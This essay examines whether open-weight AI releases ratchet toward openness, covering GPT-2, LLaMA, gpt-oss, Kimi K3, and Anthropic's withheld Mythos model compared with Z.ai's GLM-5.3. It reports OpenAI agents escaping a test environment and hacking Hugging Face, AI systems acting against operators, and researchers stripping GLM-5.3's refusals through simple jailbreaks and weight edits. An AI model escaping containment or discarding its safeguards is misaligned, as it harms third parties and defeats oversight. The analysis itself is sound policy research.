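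OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work by themselves for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It conceded that its wording was ambiguous. The text gives some support to both readings. The list of safeguards for High models contains no such exception, but the risk description next to it refers to cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The LessWrong post on the framework had pointed out the ambiguity in April 2025, long before OpenAI had a model it affected. OpenAI defended itself on the meaning of the rule and didn't rely on a rival having released something similar.

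The same post says OpenAI broke two promises in its first framework, which were to have independent outsiders audit its test results and to test versions of its models specially trained for misuse. The second version requires outside testing only where OpenAI considers it warranted, which the author called weaker but more honest. The post also says that OpenAI rushed tests to avoid delaying a launch. Of these complaints, the last is the most relevant to release pressure, though the post does not say whether the pressure came from competitors or from OpenAI's own schedule.

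OpenAI also missed its own target for updating its rules on Critical models. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, though it did not promise to. By August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. This was the first time it needed the rules for a model that might be Critical, and it had not yet updated them. In the meantime, it imposed new security and monitoring requirements and paused work that did not yet meet them.

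In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. California sued that November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, put rapid development ahead of safety, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. A company spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If Bonta is right, a developer can lose control of its models during testing, before it has to decide whether to release them.

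## How did releasing strong models openly become normal?

Developers were pointing to each other's models years before anyone wrote a clause about careless rivals, and no developer has publicly used such a clause. A developer may treat an earlier release as permission to publish, reasoning that the danger is already out there, or it may feel pressure to publish because it fears losing users to whoever published first. Both motives appear in the record since 2019, along with commercial reasons that might have led to the same releases anyway.

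### GPT-2 and an attempt at caution

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 was unusual at the time. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, pointed out that AI researchers generally shared their trained models. Most academics in the field reacted badly to the decision, and some accused OpenAI of seeking media attention. Open release was therefore already normal for research models in 2019, but companies had not yet started publishing models that were very expensive to train and close to the best in the world.

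OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps. Its partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 | What OpenAI said about other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | Some could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Many could train a model like this one |
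| August | 774 million | 6.72 | More than five had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | Some had released larger models |

In May OpenAI wrote that the "evolving replication landscape" had informed its decision about what to release. This is a fairly clear case of a developer treating others' ability to replicate its work as permission to release it. Six years later, the company compared gpt-oss with Qwen and Kimi.

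In November OpenAI gave a different reason, that people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August model's, by 0.19 points. The difference from the May model was 0.84 points, more than four times as much, so the increase looked small partly because OpenAI had already released the August model. But OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse and had been planning the final release since August, so other groups' larger models probably made little difference to its decision.

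Other developers followed OpenAI's cautious approach for a while. That August, OpenAI reported that Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had both adopted staged release. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, noting that this matched the size of the public versions of GPT-2 and of Grover, the Allen Institute's model. Precedent can therefore hold developers back as well as push them to release more, although AI21 would presumably have raised its limit as the others published more.

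OpenAI had hoped to set an example. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need past cases of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if there were none, somebody had to create them.

### From a leak to Llama 2

Staged release works only if the weights stay private between stages. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

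In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download a language model called LLaMA. Within days, somebody had put the whole model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. That June, two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask what risk assessment the company had done. They complained that LLaMA would write a note from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Hawley's office reproduced the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023).

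After LLaMA leaked, Meta's restrictions mainly affected the people who respected them. Stanford researchers had trained a model called Alpaca from LLaMA and withheld its weights while they consulted Meta, but anyone willing to ignore Meta's terms could already use LLaMA itself. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, concluded that openness was better all round and said that earlier open models, such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B, had done much more good than harm "so far". This argument from experience is reasonable, but it gets weaker whenever a new model can do things the earlier ones couldn't.

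Six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, free for research and most commercial uses. Meta (2023) noted that developers had already released dozens of large language models, and that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. It also argued that openness was safer because outsiders could find problems and help fix them. *Llama 2* (2023), the accompanying paper, adds that open releases spread AI expertise more widely.

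Meta's announcement of Llama 2 doesn't mention the leak of the first LLaMA model. Meta may have worried less about publishing Llama 2 because it had seen no disaster follow the leak. But the leak didn't make it pointless to protect Llama 2, which was a new model.

Commercial strategy explains the release of Llama 2 at least as well. Meta had given away two programming tools, React and PyTorch, that became industry standards, and it cited both in the announcement. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. Microsoft and Amazon offered Llama 2 to their cloud customers from the day of the release, so companies with far more reach than any research group were soon earning money from it.

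### DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's return

The clearest example of one release influencing another is from 2025. Eleven days after DeepSeek published R1, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman about releasing OpenAI's weights. Altman replied that the company was discussing it and that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that some colleagues disagreed and that releasing weights wasn't the top priority (Willison, 2025). In the same session, he called R1 a very good model and said OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in previous years, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*.

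More Chinese models followed. Moonshot released Kimi K2 openly that July as it tried to stay ahead of rivals such as DeepSeek, according to Chen's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*. In August OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

Altman told CNBC that if OpenAI hadn't released open models, the world would have ended up building mostly on Chinese ones. NDTV quotes him as saying that this wasn't the only factor in the decision but that it "loomed large". These statements are evidence that a rival's open release helped prompt a leading developer to make one of its own.

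OpenAI also had other reasons to release an open model. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models, and that OpenAI found it harder to justify staying fully closed as competitors caught up. It might have released one eventually even without DeepSeek's R1.

OpenAI released gpt-oss much more because of competitive pressure than because other open models had made the release seem acceptable. It did compare gpt-oss with other open models when it assessed the risks, but Altman wanted to publish because developers would otherwise build on someone else's model.

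R1 encouraged American companies to publish good models, but it didn't persuade them to publish their best. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI kept its most valuable intellectual property private. Two days after releasing its open model, OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. *Open Sourcing GPTs* describes a similar policy at Google, which published smaller models and kept its flagships closed.

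### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3. When it announced the model in July 2026, it acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives no reason for publishing the weights and cites no other developer's release as a precedent. It warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, but reports no tests of whether the model could help someone carry out an attack.

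OpenAI spent nine months in 2019 justifying the release of a model that could write plausible paragraphs. Moonshot apparently saw no need to justify releasing K3, as one would expect if open release had become normal, at least in China. According to City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026), every major Moonshot model since K2 had been open, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had also made openness a core strategy.

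But Moonshot also had good commercial reasons for an open release. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that American export controls had left Chinese developers short of advanced chips, which made it more attractive to let other companies run their models. Moonshot could still sell its own subscriptions.

The licence fits that strategy. K2's licence required products with very large audiences or revenues to display the model's name. K3's goes further. A company that sells access to AI models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot would have had most of these reasons even if Llama and R1 had never existed, but those earlier releases gave it an industry ready to host and use an open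 model.

### Who comes to depend on open models

On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, OpenRouter listed seven providers offering the model. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These companies can sell a model close to the frontier without paying to train one, so they have a direct interest in the next open release.

Chipmakers also benefit. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips, and every company that hosts the model has to buy or rent them.

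Governments gain prestige from open releases. Two days after K3 was announced, the Beijing government promoted it in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). At a conference in Shanghai that month, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing".

American officials have started to treat open models as something their country needs to be good at. The Department of Energy runs a programme to promote them, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly met several AI companies to discuss how American open models could catch up with China's. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet standards for performance and safety.

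Hedlin accepts that open weights pose unusual safety problems, but concludes that America should publish safer models, because if it withdrew, the rest of the world would use China's. This applies Altman's reasoning for gpt-oss to a whole country. The argument may well be right, but it gives each country a reason to keep publishing as long as the other does.

### The letter of July 2026

K3 also led to talk of restrictions. According to Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" and accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property through distillation. Reports followed that officials might stop American businesses from using Chinese open models.

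On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared Microsoft's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, in his first post on X. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies had signed the letter by 2 August.

The signatories cite open-source software as their precedent, which they trace back to the 1980s and which now runs most of the internet. They argue that open weights create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as between models, which lowers prices and spreads the gains. Customers can also keep control of their data and avoid being locked in to one supplier.

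The letter argues that many teams examining a model will find more of its flaws and develop better safeguards, and that defenders can use open models to simulate the attacks they expect. Hugging Face's investigation of the OpenAI break-in supports the point about defence, but Seger and colleagues' objection about fixes weakens the comparison with software.

Besides opposing early restrictions, Microsoft and the other signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and tests. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". GPT-2 shows why this approach is attractive, since the harm OpenAI feared hadn't appeared by the time it finished releasing the model. But a restriction imposed after a harm appears can prevent only later releases.

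Most of the signatories stood to benefit from open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, while Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten host open models. Artzi points out that Nvidia does well when many companies train and run models and none grows large enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models. Academics also depend on open models for their research, as Artzi says he does.

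OpenAI's support is harder to explain, because only days earlier its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". But the company gave up little by signing. The letter contains no call for anyone to publish their strongest models, and although it defends distillation in general, it supports legal action against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models".

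### Amodei's reply

According to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, even though its largest investor, Amazon, did. Dario Amodei, who had co-written OpenAI's announcement that it was withholding GPT-2, replied on 27 July.

In his reply, published by Anthropic, he says his greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He argues that it doesn't matter whether such a government publishes its models, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to its army and security services.

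His second fear is misuse and models with serious alignment problems. Open weights could make this worse, but banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

He proposed three measures instead:

1. Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. Deter large-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.
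3. Require safety tests for open and closed models alike, with China taking part.

Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses. But he doubted that wide access favours defenders, and he disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the limits on chips and distillation, which would hold back Chinese companies that compete with it on price. But Amodei rejected the ban on business use, even though it would have protected Anthropic's sales more directly than anything he proposed.

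The two sides disagree more than their wording suggests. Both oppose a ban on open weights as a category, but a safety test applied equally to everyone could have a similar effect at the frontier. A closed model with dangerous skills might pass because its developer can filter requests and ban users, while an open model with the same skills would probably fail if testers realistically assumed that somebody would remove its safeguards. Amodei mentions research, some of it Anthropic's own, on training methods that could make open models safer. Unless these methods work, mandatory testing could end open release of the most capable models, which the signatories want to avoid.

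### The danger of concentrated control

Some defenders of open weights are mainly concerned with who will hold power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do all of these jobs, a company or government that controlled the only capable systems would need far fewer people's consent, and might gain power that nobody could take back. Someone who finds this likely could accept the whole ratchet argument and still favour open release, because concentrated control could be just as irreversible as published weights.

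A small example of this dependence came in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 temporarily. Zvi Mowshowitz mentions the episode in *AI #179 Part 2*, and Willison thinks it made the signatories' concern reasonable. Customers who relied on Fable had no copy of their own. People who fear concentrated power will see that as a warning, while those who fear dangerous models will see a shutdown that worked and that no government could repeat with K3.

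In 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal warned that centralising AI expertise could entrench the largest technology companies, but they thought that, for the time being, a company could update and control a centralised model more effectively when people abused it. Artzi adds that a variety of models may keep everyone from drifting into a single way of thinking, and that models small enough to run on people's own devices help protect their privacy and autonomy. But he accepts that a few large companies are easier to regulate and to hold liable when a model breaks into someone's systems.

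Amodei's greatest fear is also of concentrated power, but he would deny chips to the governments he worries about rather than rely on spreading weights to everyone else. Publishing a model doesn't give people the computers needed to run it. A state with a hundred thousand advanced chips can run far more copies of K3 than a university with 64, so an open release may leave the balance of power roughly unchanged.

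In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks and related skills. Open models would give everyone else a way to resist someone trying to seize lasting control, unless a lead of a few months were enough to succeed.

The protection also lasts only as long as someone keeps publishing strong models, because old copies fall further behind every month. Meta was the main American source of strong open models until 2026, when it kept Muse Spark closed.

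## What happened when one developer openly released what another had held back?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model was too good at hacking to sell to the public. Less than five months later the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of a model that could do much of the same work. This is probably the best available test of the ratchet argument, because the two developers faced a similar danger and chose differently, whereas most releases differ in too many ways for a comparison to settle much.

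### What Anthropic's delay bought

Hackers break into systems through flaws in software, called vulnerabilities. An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of one. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but kept it off the market. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

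Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to find and fix their flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, added that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, like Anthropic's model, could complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 was also a closed model.

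Within about six weeks, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and there the fixes came slowly:

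| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | About five months after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 or 202 |

The May figures for reports and patches come from Anthropic's dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quoted the next day. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compiled the later ones and found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patches while its detailed ledger listed only 202. Where both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated a flaw, Claude called 91.5% of them serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own data on vulnerabilities, but anyone can check the ledger. The security writer Bruce Schneier had complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and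 that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. (Schneier (2026) did so in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*.)

Anthropic had reasons for both. The software industry usually waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, so that users can update before attackers learn about it. People also have to confirm each finding and write a fix. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

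The delay helped Mozilla and other organisations with spare staff, but did less for volunteer-maintained software. Between May and late summer, maintainers of the scanned projects patched roughly 100 flaws a month by Anthropic's higher count. At that rate, a few more months would barely have reduced the backlog. More people to check and fix the flaws would have helped more than a longer delay.

### Z.ai's two weeks

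Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. But Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had developed "faster than we expected". DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes this to Z.ai rewarding the model for finding flaws, which improved its skill at exploiting them more than the company intended.

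Besides competing with Anthropic, Z.ai objected to its approach. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't decide who gets them. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe its plan for an "Open Source Shield", which would audit selected projects and give defenders access to the model. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai also said it had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Hugging Face had already used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to deal with the July break-in by OpenAI's agents.

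The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports. GLM-5.2 had come with the permissive MIT licence, but GLM-5.3's licence requires some large companies that host models to pass a security review by Z.ai. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons.

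The two-week delay gave Z.ai time to test its model but left defenders very little time to prepare. Maintainers needed about two weeks to patch one serious flaw from Glasswing. Z.ai had also built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these don't cover downloaded copies.

The precautions were also incomplete. DeepLearning.AI reports that Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence, apparently while it was still holding back the larger one. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and cost $20.40.

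### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

Fasano and colleagues published their tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In one test, the models had to turn flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into complete exploits. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. This difference could easily be due to chance. In the other test, of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

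Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was preparing to go public, so it had an interest in making an open rival look dangerous. But tests by others give a similar picture of GLM-5.3's abilities. Z.ai itself reported strong results, and the Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives the results of simulated multi-stage attacks that the security firm Irregular ran with the model in October. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

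| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for Chrome (ExploitBench) | Anthropic | 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% |
| Full control of a program | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, with credit for partial progress | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Exploits built within six hours (ExploitGym) | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
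| Attacks with several stages | Irregular | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a similar test |

The two ExploitBench results compare GLM-5.3 with different models and use different scoring, so they need not conflict. Anthropic counted only complete exploits and compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, from April. Z.ai gave credit for partial progress and compared it with the newer Mythos 5. Together, the tests suggest that by August GLM-5.3 had roughly reached the level of the model Anthropic withheld in April, while the best closed models had improved further.

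GLM-5.3's scores at finding flaws may also be somewhat inflated. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the results in the successful runs that Irregular examined. Some of those flaws may have been in its training data. Recalling known flaws would be less useful to an attacker looking for ones nobody knows about, but in Anthropic's tests, researchers working with GLM-5.3 found several new flaws, including some in a web browser.

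The larger difference between the two models is in their safeguards. GLM-5.3 normally refused openly malicious requests, but Fasano and colleagues got past its refusals between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. When the researchers altered the weights, refusals fell from above 90% to about 2% or 3% on two of three tests, and the model kept most of its general scientific ability. Other people had published altered versions within days of the release. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 didn't refuse any of the offensive tasks it was given.

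Outsiders can't alter Claude's weights, so the comparison partly measures the difference between open and closed models and would have been unfavourable to almost any open developer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

### A lead of about four months

The capability gap is the number of months by which the best open models trail the best closed ones. It is roughly how long software defenders have to prepare before criminals can download a model with abilities that only closed models had.

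The July estimate of four to seven months comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models in two ways. The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The second test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Similar tests had put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025.

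These figures are approximate. Nobody defended the simulated networks, and AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them a little. The institute also warned that one couldn't tell from its July results whether open models would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 came close about a month later.

In a separate assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier. In July, CAISI (2026) had found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was also a gap of four months. By CAISI's estimates, the gap hardly changed over the summer, even though the open models improved a great deal.

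The gap could be smaller than four months for people who couldn't pass vetting, because CAISI's comparison included American models that only vetted users could get. A criminal without that access might have found an altered GLM-5.3 more helpful than any closed model they could buy.

The gap in what companies have built is probably larger than the gap in what they have released. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic usually take months. Comparing release dates therefore makes the Chinese companies look closer to the American ones than they are. The larger gap matters for judging who could build the most dangerous model, but the release gap matters for criminal use, because criminals can use only the models they can get.

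GLM-5.3 also shows how suddenly an open model can gain a particular skill. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, then the leading open model, on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. It didn't achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of them, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20. GLM-5.3 later achieved this kind of break-in using the same base model as GLM-5.2, with more training. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so another organisation with enough money and expertise might have done something similar even if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3.

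### October, and Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if somebody had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of serious harm. Lambert expected more security incidents, but saw them as an acceleration of existing trends. Others had predicted worse, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states.

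Then in October, many critical vulnerabilities became public, including one called PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code. People started calling the month "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were struggling to keep up. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals, and hackers were suspected of stealing billions.

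It isn't clear how much GLM-5.3 contributed to any of this. Attackers with a powerful new tool could cause a rush of disclosures, but so could defenders finding and reporting more flaws. Mythos Preview had been finding flaws since April, and because publication could wait up to 90 days, some flaws that researchers found over the summer would have become public in the autumn anyway. Lambert's best guess is that the work of finding and fixing flaws had sped up, and he takes the strain on responders as a sign that the system was working. He also points out that thieves have robbed cryptocurrency companies for many years, so we can learn little about AI from the Binance case.

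In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October 2026, Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it. He is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry maintains its software. He also gives more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. But he argues that a software flaw alone is still not enough to cause harm. For example, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a real attacker would still have to get people to visit it.

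The quiet first month is weaker evidence for Lambert's original claim than it seems. Defenders had had access to Mythos Preview for almost five months when GLM-5.3 came out, and Mozilla and others had fixed many of the flaws an attacker could have used. If the weights had leaked in April, attackers would have had the same tool before any of that work was done. A month is also a short time to judge by, since companies often discover break-ins long after they happen. But the evidence does count against the most dramatic predictions, that disaster would follow soon after criminals got hold of such a model.

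### The case for giving everyone access

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks restrictions are the wrong response altogether. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that the outcome depends on who adopts the new tools fastest, and that defenders have some advantages. There are more of them, they have more computing power, and they control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. They also have more to gain, because skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, while defenders are losing and badly need better tools.

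He would make closed models widely available for security work, with monitoring to catch abuse. Attackers are unlikely to rely on a service that can watch and block them, particularly when they can download a model only a few months behind. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open models. He fears that companies in democratic countries will otherwise let Chinese models run commands on their servers, which he considers a greater danger than the extra help American open models would give attackers.

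Saxe wrote this in July, before GLM-5.3, and he doesn't think open models are harmless. In another post, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he warns that private AI agents could help criminals at many stages of an attack. He argues that nobody can stop these abilities from spreading, so defenders should concentrate on using them better.

Glasswing supports only part of his case. Organisations that control their own software, such as Mozilla, used better tools to fix flaws quickly. But much of the internet runs on software that volunteers maintain, and there AI found flaws far faster than anyone could fix them. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Wider access to AI would help most where someone has time to act on what it finds, so Z.ai's offer to help open-source projects will be worth more if it includes money for that work.

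Saxe's argument about Chinese models resembles the ones Altman gave for gpt-oss and Hedlin gave for American policy, so it adds to the same pressure to publish. But Saxe is an outside researcher, and his argument affects the ratchet only if developers act on it.

### Did other developers follow?

GLM-5.3 combined dangerous abilities with weak safeguards, so it looks like the kind of release that developers anticipated in their clauses about careless rivals. If release norms ratchet toward openness, GLM-5.3 should have made other companies more willing to publish similar models, relax their safeguards or let more people use their restricted models.

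OpenAI was the first leading rival to respond publicly. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement and warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't announce a matching release. Anthropic responded in September by renewing its call for safety tests and asking developers to add safeguards to models with advanced hacking skills.

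Anthropic argued that defenders would need access to more capable AI as these abilities spread. That argument could become a reason to open a restricted model to one group of users after another. But giving more defenders supervised access is a much smaller step than publishing weights, and Anthropic had planned to widen access well before GLM-5.3 existed. In May it wrote that it hoped to release models like Mythos generally once it had better safeguards. By August it was selling Claude Fable 5 with those safeguards and reserving Mythos 5, the version without them, for vetted organisations.

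In June, about a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, "more permissive and capable", according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI may have been responding to Z.ai, given the timing, but Axios doesn't report that as the reason. The new version also beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on important tests, so OpenAI may have been responding to a closed rival.

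Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 within days of calls for the industry to slow down, including from its own chief executive. The timing suggests that it is hard for developers to slow down while competing, but both models are closed and no evidence links their release to Z.ai's.

Z.ai changed its behaviour more visibly than any other company, becoming more careful. It had published GLM-5.2 under a looser licence and without a comparable delay. For GLM-5.3, it copied parts of Project Glasswing, including early access for chosen partners, and its announcement echoed Anthropic's language. As with GPT-2 in 2019, one developer's caution gave others an example to imitate. The imitation was limited, because Z.ai restricted the weights for only two weeks.

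These responses mostly date from the first weeks after the release, which is early to look for a ratchet. OpenAI cited Qwen and Kimi in the model card for gpt-oss, so a developer that used GLM-5.3 to justify a later release might well cite it in its own model card. The next strong open model from China will also be a good test, because its developer could either wait for safety tests, as Z.ai did, or publish immediately on the grounds that anyone can already download GLM-5.3.

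## How could open releases lead to loss of human control?

The ratchet argument ends with people losing control of AI systems themselves, which is worse than criminals using GLM-5.3 in attacks they still control. An open release could contribute to this loss of control in at least three ways. Someone could run a model that turns against people's intentions, and no developer could shut down every copy. An open model close behind the leading developers' systems could leave them less time to make their own, stronger systems safe. And if dangerous models were widespread, governments might be unable to enforce a halt.

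All of this matters only if AI systems sometimes act against their operators' wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own systems had done so on a large scale.

### Models that copy themselves

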